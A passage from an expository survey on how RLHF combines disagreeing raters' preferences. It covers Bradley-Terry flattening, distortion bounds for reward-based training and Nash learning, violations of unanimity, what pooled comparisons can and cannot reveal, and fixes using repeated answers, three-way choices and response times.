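Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because it results from limited budgets. They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair replace each pair's labels with a single majority verdict before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. With the five raters, a wins two contests, b one and c none, so a comes first. If the majority verdicts are correct, a response that beats every rival stays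 first no matter how common the other responses are. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already reduce their labels to majority verdicts, usually because they regard disagreement as noise.

This procedure discards the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. It doesn't solve the problem of clones either. When the three groups of raters see both c and a paraphrase of c, b wins two majority contests and a wins only one, so adding the paraphrase again puts b first.

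## How far the fitted reward can be from raters' welfare

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% prefer B by 4 units. If each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 73.1% of the time and the second group picks it 1.8% of the time. Overall, A wins 51.7% of comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.07. But B is better on average by 0.5 units, because 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. Training on this reward therefore pushes the policy towards A, even though raters value it less on average and the reward reproduces their pooled choices exactly.

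This happens because the logistic curve flattens strong preferences. The first unit of difference raises a rater's probability of picking the better response from 50% to 73%, while the fourth raises it only from 95% to 98%. Even if the minority preferred B by a million units, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons. If the curve were a straight line, we could calculate the average difference in utility from the pooled win rate. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other curve, two populations can have the same win rate but different average utilities. For instance, the data in the original example would look the same if every rater preferred A by 0.07.

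### Whether utilities can be added

The claim that B is better on average assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry model, a unit is the difference at which someone picks the better response 73% of the time, so it measures how consistently people choose. The minority may register 4 units where the majority register 1 only because they choose more carefully. If so, the choice matters equally to both groups, and A is better on average by 0.4.

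Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but it concerns people who choose between lotteries. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to justify average utility as the target for a reward model, but acknowledges that its utilities are for definite responses, not lotteries. The results below assume that average utility is meaningful and concern how much of it a method can lose.

### What no method can guarantee

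*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted reward as the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons. In the paper's model, each rater gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1 and picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a rater who compares a response of utility 1 with a response of utility 0 picks the worse one 0.7% of the time.

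A method's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that raters could end up with half the average utility that was possible. The ratio depends on utility levels as well as differences. Dividing the opening example's utilities by 4 and setting β to 4 fits it into this model. If each group values its less preferred response at 0, the averages are 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B, a ratio of 1.71. If the majority instead values A at 1 and B at 0.75, the comparisons are the same but the ratio is only 1.18.

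Gölz and colleagues prove that when each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, the best response can have about 2.5 times the average utility of the one a method picks, even with unlimited raters. Suppose 2.5% of raters value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining raters value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's strong preference then cancels out the majority's weak one, so every response wins half its comparisons against every other. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, and each of the others has about 0.010. The data don't distinguish the special response from the others, so a method can only pick arbitrarily, and with many responses it will almost always pick one of the others.

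If each rater makes several comparisons, a method could use patterns within one person's answers. The bound still applies to any method that, like most sensible voting rules, rarely chooses a response that loses to every other. Gölz and colleagues adjust the example so that the special response narrowly loses to every other, and such methods then rarely choose it.

For large β, the bound grows roughly like β/2, so more reliable raters make the guarantee weaker. Occasional mistakes are informative because people make more of them when they care less. Suppose raters never make mistakes. If 51% value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0, then A wins although B is worth 96 times as much on average. The ratio has no upper limit, because the majority's 0.01 could be any smaller positive number. Gölz and colleagues consider a more realistic case, in which raters pick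 the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. Then β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

### Reward-based training and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy that no rival policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Its distortion exactly matches the lower bound. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Write U(x) for the average utility of x and p(x, y) for the share of comparisons that x wins against y. Then

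p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y))

L is 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at zero. The smaller constant, ℓ, is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, the slope of the line joining the curve's points at 0 and β. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is zero or positive, so U(y) is at most L/ℓ times U(x). L/ℓ equals the lower bound above. A policy from Nash learning wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Its average utility is therefore at least ℓ/L times the highest achievable.

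A fitted reward has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on how far training may move the policy, reward-based training leads the policy to produce the response with the highest Borda score. That response wins at least as often as the best response does against the mix of responses in the data, but it may not beat the best response directly. The proof therefore needs the inequality twice, which squares the factor. The table gives the bounds for β = 5.

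| | No limit on how far the policy moves | A limit on how far it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Best any method can guarantee | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reward-based training | more than 2.5, at most 6.4 | no comparable guarantee; the worst case grows exponentially with β |

These are worst cases, and Nash learning doesn't always do better. In the opening example it also chooses A, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons.

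### When the data and the policy contain different responses

The exponential loss can arise when raters mostly compare responses that the policy can't write. Suppose β = 5 and there are three responses, a, b and c, of which the policy can't write c. Of the raters, 97% value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 3% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The responses they compare come from another model, which writes c 150 times as often as it writes a or b.

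Almost all the data about a and b therefore come from comparisons with c. Against c, b wins 3.6% of the time and a only 3.2%, because b has a few strong supporters. When a and b are compared directly, a wins 71% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the fit much, so b gets the higher reward.

This would do no harm if the policy could write c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting policy never writes c, writes a and b equally often, and can move far enough in training to settle on either one. Reward-based training then settles on b, which has an average utility of 0.03, while a has 0.194, more than six times as much. The factor is about 500 at β = 10 if the majority's value for a is reduced to 0.1, the minority is 0.02%, and c is even more dominant in the data. Nash learning would choose a in both cases because it takes the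 direct comparison between a and b into account.

The distortion can be larger if developers don't draw the two responses in each pair independently. With independent draws, every response is compared with the same mix of alternatives, whereas with correlated draws, different responses can be compared with different alternatives, and the fit has to link them through chains of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that for correlated pairs, the distortion of reward-based training has no upper limit at any β.

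A chain of comparisons can distort the fitted reward. For example, suppose that β = 5 and everyone values a at 0.01, b at 0 and c at 0.2, while a fourth response, d, is worth 1 to a quarter of raters and 0 to the rest. Nearly all the data compare b with d, d with c, or c with a.

| Pair | Share won by the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| b against d | 37.7% | −0.50 |
| d against c | 44.7% | −0.21 |
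| c against a | 72.1% | 0.95 |

Adding the log-odds along the chain puts b's reward 0.23 above a's, although every rater values a more than b. The curve flattens the strong preferences of d's supporters, so d wins less often than a response that every rater valued at 0.25, d's average. Such a response would beat b 78% of the time and c 56% of the time. Measured in log-odds, the flattening overrates b against d by 0.75 and underrates d against c by 0.46, so the errors don't cancel along the chain. If the policy can write only a or b, training makes it write b, which every rater values at zero.

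Chatbot Arena also ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its pairs aren't independent draws either. They suggest testing whether other ways of combining the votes would depend less on which models are paired.

### A defence of reward-based training

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the responses that raters compare have the same distribution as the starting policy's responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author (Haghtalab) with the earlier paper, answers this for a version of reward-based training that caps the size of rewards. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two distributions. When they match, distortion grows at most in proportion to β, and no method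 could improve on that by more than a constant factor.

When responses in the data are distributed differently from the starting policy's output, Oko and colleagues find that in a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times B. B is an upper bound on the mismatch, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting policy's output. If no response is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. In the example with three responses, the starting policy never writes c, so no finite B applies. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

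The source of the comparisons therefore matters. A developer who asks raters to compare current responses from its own model is close to the favourable case, but one who reuses a public dataset or another developer's reward model may not be. Even in the favourable case, the guarantee allows a loss that grows with β, and it applies only to the average over everyone.

### Groups that the average leaves out

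A policy can give raters high average utility but serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider a chatbot that can tailor its answers to a user's groups, which might be identified from account settings. Their algorithm learns one policy that asymptotically meets the bound of Gölz and colleagues within every group, even if the groups overlap. It needs only one comparison from each user. The number of users needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

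The main difficulty is that groups overlap. If they were separate, developers could run Nash learning on each one. But a user who belongs to several groups can receive only one distribution over responses, and learning a separate policy for every combination of 20 groups could mean solving about a million learning problems. The algorithm instead keeps a distribution for each group, gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions, and updates each of those groups after the user's comparison.

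Brodkey and colleagues also show that losses should be small when a group's members mostly agree. A group's internal disagreement is the average utility that members would get from their own favourites, minus the average they would get from the best single distribution for the whole group. With enough data, the policy's average utility falls short of that best distribution's by at most (L/ℓ − 1) times the disagreement. If, at β = 5, members would average 0.90 with their own favourites and 0.85 with the best single distribution, the policy gives them at least 0.77, while the general bound guarantees only 0.34. The same reasoning applies to ordinary Nash learning if the whole population counts as one group, so its loss is also small when the population mostly agrees.

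Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and giving the algorithm one simulated comparison per person. These comparisons always followed the ratings, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. The average distortion in the worst-served group was still only 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for serving coffees at random. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but left several groups worse off than random service would have.

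In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The algorithm scored 1.07 and Nash learning scored 1.36. Both tests suggest that typical losses are far below the worst case, but neither included reward-based training, and the second used no human ratings.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study who gains and who loses from a policy. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. A policy's effects then reduce to its impact, a list of how much more or less of each feature it delivers than choosing at random between two responses. If a policy delivers 0.3 more detail and 0.1 more warmth, someone with weights of 2 on detail and −1 on warmth gains 0.5, and someone with weights of −1 on detail and 2 on warmth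 loses 0.1.

Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least as a limit, so the possible impacts form a convex set. Average utility is linear in the impact, so maximising it means moving as far as possible through the set in the direction of people's average weights. Developers can add conditions, such as a limit on how much any person or group may lose, without making the problem much harder. But they need an estimate of each person's or group's weights, which a single reward function fitted to pooled comparisons doesn't provide.

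### Rejecting what everyone prefers

Gita and Hal's representative consumer preferred a price rise that made both of them worse off. A fitted reward can similarly contradict a preference that all the raters share. Identifying this failure, unlike identifying a low average, doesn't require comparing utilities between people. It happened in the earlier example of answers of different lengths, where the reward was linear in length but no rater's ranking was. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that it can happen even when every rater ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features that the reward uses.

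The following example is a variation on its construction. Four responses have scores for detail and warmth, measured relative to some standard answer.

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.002 | 0.003 |

Two thirds of raters want more of both features and weigh them equally, so they rank a first, then b, d and c. The other third want less detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank d first, then c, b and a. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best linear reward is about 0.35 times detail plus 0.18 times warmth. This gives d a slightly lower reward than c, even though every rater prefers d to c.

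The error on c and d matters even though they are almost identical, because a linear reward applies the same weights to every response. Suppose one new response has a warmth of 3 and no extra detail, and another has a detail of 2 and no extra warmth. Every rater prefers the first, but the fitted reward scores it 0.53 and the second about 0.70.

As with the answers of different lengths, comparisons between very different responses dominate the fit, and getting the small unanimous difference wrong adds little to the loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. Disputed comparisons penalise large rewards in either direction, which limits how large the weights can be, and the fit puts weight where it reduces the loss most.

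If raters compare all pairs equally often, a reward function that can give each response any number will score x above y whenever everyone prefers x to y. Any rater with a consistent ranking who prefers y to some third response also prefers x to it. So x wins at least as often as y against every other response, and it wins every comparison with y. This gives x a higher Borda score and therefore a higher reward. The result can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. In the earlier example with a chain of comparisons, raters seldom compared a and b with the same responses, and the fit put b first although everyone valued a more.

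A more flexible reward model doesn't fully solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a simple neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their examples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible, with d(d + 1) + 2 responses for a polynomial of degree d, or 14 for a cubic. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the kind of network behind language models, if the architecture is fixed and the parameters are bounded. Nobody has shown how often this failure occurs in real reward models.

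Unanimity is rare among many raters, but Hollender and Kraiczy also consider treating principles as voters. Some developers judge responses against a short list of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each principle can count as one voter. Violating unanimity then means giving a response a lower reward than another that is both less helpful and more harmful.

Reducing each pair's labels to a majority verdict, as many developers do, doesn't help. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that any method of choosing a linear reward from majority verdicts alone can also contradict a unanimous preference. The paper proposes a different voting rule that respects unanimity, while Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the data.

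The difference between two responses' features has a direction and a length. Suppose comparisons cover all directions equally, every difference has the same length, and at least two raters have different priorities. Then the best linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, including those about responses nobody has compared.

With such data, the weights in the Bradley-Terry fit point in the direction of the average of the raters' own weights, after scaling each rater's weights to length one. So if every rater prefers x to y, the fitted reward also ranks x above y. In the example with four responses, the weight on warmth would be about 3.4 times the weight on detail, and the new response with a warmth of 3 would get the higher reward, as every rater wants. The scaling discards how strongly each rater feels, so a reward that respects unanimity can still be far from maximising average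 utility.

Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure can return if comparisons cover all directions equally but are longer in some directions than in others. Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling feature differences during training. To even out the directions, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to comparisons in rare directions or collecting new comparisons. They prove the result only for perfectly even coverage and leave open how close to even a real dataset must be.

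Even perfect coverage doesn't make the fitted reward follow majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the reward should follow them. Suppose raters form two camps with different weights. If one camp's share fell from 51% to 49%, a reward that always followed the majority would switch completely from that camp's weights to the other's, while the fitted weights would move only slightly.

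## What pooled choices reveal about individual raters

Developers learn only how often each response beats each of the others, no matter how many anonymous comparisons they collect. In the earlier example, 70% of raters prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 4, so raters value B more on average. A wins 51.7% of the comparisons, but it would have the same win rate if every rater preferred A by 0.07 units. The data therefore don't determine even which response raters value more on average.

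Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn how responses rank by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, in any setting with at least two responses, two types of rater and choice probabilities that change continuously with utility. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a similar result about finding the model that people prefer most. One model might fix a factual error on one prompt while another improves the style of a different answer, and comparisons don't record which improvement matters more.

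If we also assume the symmetry condition described earlier, *The Sign Estimator* recovers the order of average utilities from pairwise choices. It changes the loss so that the fit depends on which response most raters prefer in each pair, not on the size of the majority. This method does not recover the order in the 70/30 example.

### Two populations with identical comparisons

Anonymous pairs can also hide which rankings people hold. Suppose no rater makes mistakes, and each population below splits evenly between two rankings.

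| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | a, b, c and c, b, a | a, c, b and b, c, a |
| Result for every pair | 50% each | 50% each |
| First choices among all three | half a, half c | half a, half b |

Each population contains two opposite rankings, so every pair splits evenly and the fitted rewards are equal. But a developer who could offer two models would want to give population 1 a and c, and population 2 a and b. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six language models, in which two different populations produce the same comparisons and therefore the same Bradley-Terry ranking.

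Three options have six possible rankings, whose shares add up to one, so there are five unknown shares but only three win rates. First choices among all three supply the two missing numbers. Anyone who prefers j to k either ranks j first or ranks i, then j, then k. Therefore

share who rank i, j, k = share who prefer j to k − share who rank j first

In population 1, half the raters prefer b to c and nobody ranks b first, so half must rank a, b, c.

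With four options, even choices from every possible list can fail to reveal how common each ranking is. Suppose one population is split evenly between the rankings a > b > c > d and b > a > d > c, and another is split evenly between a > b > d > c and b > a > c > d. In both, half prefer a to b, half prefer c to d, and everyone prefers a and b to the other two. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d. No single choice can show this, because nobody picks c or d from a list that contains a or b. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) shows more generally that choices from varying lists only partly determine how common each ranking is. A complete ranking from each person would determine this fully.

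Knowing that some rankings never occur would also help. Chambers and Turansick (2025) study the condition that, in every group of possible rankings, at least one has a top section that no other ranking in the group shares. The four rankings above fail this condition because two start with a, two start with b, two have a, b and c as their top three, and two have a, b and d. If any one of the four is impossible, the other three meet the condition, and choices determine their shares. In Manzini (2026), an observer has some qualitative knowledge of how each type of person chooses, and total choices determine how common each type is if and only if the types behave differently enough.

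### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply the same idea to raters who make random mistakes. They assume that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights that differ between raters. If each rater makes only one comparison, even comparisons from infinitely many raters don't determine the distribution of weights. In their proof, half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. The raters then split evenly on every pair, whatever the weights are.

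Suppose a short, a medium and a long response differ only in length. Half the raters gain 2 units of utility with each step up in length, and the other half lose 2. Raters split evenly on every pair, as they would if nobody cared about length. When they choose among all three, the medium response gets 11.7% of the choices, compared with 33.3% if nobody cared, because each group favors either the shortest or the longest response.

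Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and others to show that one choice among three or more responses from each rater determines the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited raters. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Utility is linear in known features, and choices follow the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists.
- The features of each response can vary in every direction around zero.
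- Raters' weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it.

The last condition holds for most common distributions. Independence is more doubtful when people write their own prompts, as they do on Chatbot Arena, because people who ask for poems may also judge poems differently from people who don't. The linear form matters too, since the example with four options shows that without such structure, choices from lists can fail to reveal how preferences vary among raters.

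Under the same assumptions, pairwise comparisons can determine the average weights, though not the full distribution. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so for very similar responses the win rate depends on the average difference in utility. In the 70/30 example, if developers could write versions of A and B whose features differ only a tenth as much, the majority would prefer A's version by 0.1 and the minority would prefer B's by 0.4. A's version would win only 48.8% of comparisons, which correctly puts B ahead. Developers would need about 7,000 comparisons to distinguish 48.8% from an even split with reasonable confidence. The method also requires that, for every rater, a tenth of the difference in features means a tenth of the difference in utility.

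Chidambaram and colleagues tested the value of a third option on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice from either two or three phrases, and an algorithm sorted users into types and trained a model for each type. For the two opposite personalities, the best model predicted 58.4% of preferences correctly when users chose among three phrases, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% when they chose between two. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65.1% against 63.4%. Models trained with the true personality labels and more data reached between 71% and 77%, so the third option closed only part of the gap.

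*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) examines correlations, meaning whether people who like one response also tend to like another. It assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across raters. If all responses have the same average utility, raters split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations, so pairwise choices can't reveal them. Choices of the best of three determine both the averages and the correlations, once an arbitrary zero and scale are fixed. For n responses, the number of choices required grows roughly as n², and no method can do much better. But the guarantee also includes a factor of (1/γ)²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on how common each ranking of any three responses is. With γ = 0.1 this factor is 10²⁴, so the theorem gives little idea of how much data a real project would need.

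### Asking the same rater again

The opening section compared two populations. In the first, every rater picks x two thirds of the time. In the second, two thirds of raters always pick x and the rest never do. Two different raters disagree 4/9 of the time in both populations. If developers ask one rater the same question twice, her answers differ 4/9 of the time in the first population and never in the second.

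Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) measure this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. They score each answer as 1 or −1 and define persistent disagreement as the variance, across raters, of each rater's average answer. This equals twice the gap between how often different raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with herself. Here it is 0 for the inconsistent raters and 8/9 for the consistent ones.

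An even split can also come from raters who have no preference but must pick something. Repeated answers don't distinguish these raters from those with weak, unstable preferences, but an option to abstain does. It makes sense for a developer to average out carelessness, but to personalise when tastes differ and to ask a better question when raters can't choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. The method assumes that repeated answers are independent, so a rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it would appear to have a firm preference.

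Estimating average utility takes more repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, consider raters who compare the same two models on the same task d times. Suppose a rater picks x in W of those comparisons. In Bradley-Terry units, one of their estimates of her utility difference is

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

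If she picks x with probability p, the average value of this estimate is

Σₖ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k, for k from 1 to d

With infinitely many terms, the sum would be ln(p / (1 − p)), her true utility difference. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows.

In the 70/30 example, the true average difference is −0.5, which favours B. With one answer per rater, the estimate averages 0.03 and favours A. It still favours A with four answers, narrowly favours B with five, and reaches −0.13 with ten. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with ln(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' average utilities, and that no method can improve on this rate. For a cruder method, which averages each rater's best-fitting utility within the permitted range, the number grows with 1/Δ². They also give a randomised method that needs many repeats from a few raters but only a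 constant number on average.

Few existing datasets come close to this. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Developers could instead ask each rater about many different pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if utility is linear, one rater's choice probabilities on sufficiently varied pairs determine her weights, but this requires at least as many pairs as features. A realistic reward model has very many features, and a single answer to each pair doesn't reveal a probability.

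### Linked answers and direct training

Even two answers from each rater permit an approximate correction to direct preference optimization. Let m be the average difference in utility between two responses and V its variance across raters. Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled win rate by

σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

where σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. Standard training keeps only σ(m). To estimate V, they take the covariance between two answers that one rater would give to the same question and divide it by the squared slope of the curve at m. The two answers in the data can concern different prompts, because a model trained on many linked answers can predict this covariance. With anonymous data, they prove, no estimator that works by minimising an average loss can learn V reliably.

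In a simulation with three types of rater, standard training favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average utility. The correction is less dependable when raters differ greatly. In the 70/30 example, where m is −0.5 and V is 5.25, the formula predicts that A wins 52.9% of the time, close to the true 51.7%. But the logistic curve flattens the minority's strong preference, so the covariance method would estimate V at only 1.9. With that estimate, the formula predicts 43.3%, so fitting it to the observed win rate would not recover the true average.

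Suppose instead that developers have far more information, with one rater of every type judging each pair, and all types equally common. Write Δᵤ for the amount by which type u prefers x to y. Each type's odds of picking x are e^Δᵤ, so multiplying over types gives

P(all pick x) / P(all pick y) = e^(Σᵤ Δᵤ)

The unanimous cases therefore reveal the sum of the utility differences, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a consistent loss, meaning one that leads to the policy with the highest average utility when data is unlimited.

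The loss discards every pair on which the types disagree. If we represent the 70/30 example by ten types, seven of which prefer A, all ten agree about once in 10,300 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss that trains the policy directly can use the comparisons on which types disagree. Direct training uses only the policy's probabilities, which correspond to average utilities. When types disagree, the odds depend on which types took which side. If type 1 picks x and all the others pick y, the odds of this pattern over its reverse depend on Δ₁ minus the other types' differences, which the average doesn't determine.

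They also tested the loss on chatbot responses, using three simulated types of rater who cared only about length. A reward model trained on unanimous labels agreed with average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. For direct training, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. To make every label unanimous, the researchers kept drawing new answers until all three types agreed, so the gain came from using many more answers than the comparison accounts for. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results is also consistent and uses all the data, but it takes more compute and storage.

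Even a complete record of everyone's choices determines each type's utilities only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, if a combined reward's ranking of responses doesn't depend on those constants, the reward must be a weighted sum of the types' utilities plus a constant. Maximising the utility of the worst-off type doesn't meet this requirement, because adding 100 to one type's utilities could change which type is worst off.

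### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times contain information that the choices lack. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility from a single answer per anonymous rater.

They assume a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for quick decisions. A rater's leaning starts at zero and moves randomly, with an average velocity v equal to her utility for A minus her utility for B, so it tends to move toward the response she prefers. She picks A when her leaning reaches b and B when it reaches −b. The boundary b measures caution and is the same for everyone. If we ignore response times, this is the Bradley-Terry model, because she picks A with probability σ(2bv).

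With b = 1, the majority in the 70/30 example has v = 0.5 and takes 0.92 units of time to answer on average, while the minority has v = −2 and takes 0.48. The average over all raters is 0.79. A population in which everyone preferred A by 0.07 would choose A just as often but take longer to answer, almost exactly 1 unit on average.

To estimate the average of v, Echenique and colleagues count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time t, and average the results. The weight is

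w(t) = Σₖ (cₖ²/t − 1) e^(−cₖ²/2t) / Σₖ (−1)ᵏ cₖ e^(−cₖ²/2t)

where cₖ = (2k + 1)b and k runs from 0 upwards. With b = 1, an answer after 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one after 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one after 1 has a weight of 0.16. Fast answers therefore dominate.

This works because, for a rater with a given v, the choice and the response time are independent. Her choice, scored as 1 or −1, averages tanh(bv), and the weight averages v / tanh(bv), so her weighted choice averages their product, v. The average weighted choice over all raters is therefore the average of v, however much the raters differ.

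The boundary b is unknown, but it can be estimated from the fastest answers, because their frequency depends mainly on how far a rater's leaning has to move before the rater answers. Echenique and colleagues average e^(−λt) over all answers. When λ is large, only the fastest answers have any influence on this average. Its negative logarithm, divided by √(2λ), approaches b as λ and the number of answers grow together at suitable rates. They improve the estimate by combining two values of λ. If utility is linear in features, regressing the weighted choices on the feature differences then recovers the average weights. With unlimited data, using these average weights to pick the best response would give a distortion of 1, the lowest possible value.

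In simulations, the standard fit's error stopped falling as data accumulated, while the new estimator's error kept shrinking. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They fitted each person separately, averaged the results, and measured how closely each method recovered the direction of that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the new estimator came within about 4 degrees of that direction and the standard fit within about 6.5. The standard fit was already close, however, and these decisions involved only two features.

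When raters compare long answers, they spend much of the time reading rather than deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for time not spent deciding and for differences in caution, but their main results assume that all raters have the same decision boundary. If some raters are slower because they are more cautious, the method could underestimate the strength of their preferences. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

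### What total demand reveals

Economists face a similar problem when they know only total purchases. Brown and Matzkin showed that economists who also know individual incomes can test whether consumers are rational. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev showed that total demand alone determines the distribution of preferences and incomes in some cases. This holds when everyone wants goods in fixed proportions, like the two farmers, or when there are two goods and preferences are linear.

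In the linear case, someone who values a loaf of bread as much as v units of milk spends everything on bread while a loaf costs less than v units of milk, and everything on milk once it costs more. As the price of bread rises past some people's limits, bread's share of total spending falls by the share of income those people hold. Plotting bread's share against its price therefore gives the whole distribution of v. Raters' choices between two responses give only one point on such a curve. A developer could imitate a price by adding a delay to one response, but would need to know how much the delay lowers each rater's utility.

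For other families, many populations produce the same demand. Suppose Ella and Finn have equal incomes, and Ella spends 20% of hers on bread while Finn spends 80% of his, with the rest going to milk. Together they buy the same amounts as two people who each spend half on bread, or as one person who buys only bread and one who buys only milk. If the price of bread halves, the average gain is equivalent to 44.5% more income for Ella and Finn, 41.4% for the two who spend half, and 50% for the two who each buy one good. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev prove that the representative consumer's gain, here 41.4%, is always the lowest average gain consistent with the demand.

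Halving one price can't be worth more to anyone than doubling her income, so total demand limits the average gain to a fairly narrow range in this example. Win rates don't limit raters' average utilities in this way.

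## Methods that keep raters' differences

A developer who records which rater made each comparison can fit a richer model than a single reward function. How much this helps depends on how much raters differ, and whether they differ in what they want, how they use a rating scale, or only how carefully they answer.

### How much raters disagree

Raters in three well-known RLHF projects agreed only 63% to 77% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement in such datasets to real differences in preference. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among its own raters and gives 60% to 75% as a comparison.

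A rater may agree with her own earlier answers no more often than she agrees with other raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Someone who picks her favourite 80% of the time on each occasion would agree with herself at that rate, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The rates of agreement within and between raters come from different tasks, so we can't subtract one from the other to find how much disagreement lasts. But they are close enough that low agreement between raters is weak evidence of conflicting tastes.

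Better evidence requires several people to rate the same item and each person to give many answers. Few datasets offer both. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating by its 1,500 participants to a profile of the rater. But each conversation has a single participant, so, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out, no two people rate the same item. MultiPref, another public dataset, has answers from two crowdworkers and two experts on each of 10,461 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* finds that the two groups often disagree about individual comparisons, yet both rank the six language models in the same order. The ranking hides the disagreement because it averages over so many comparisons.

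The Community Alignment dataset comes closest to offering both many comparisons per person and many people per prompt. It contains 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The median person made 67, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts.

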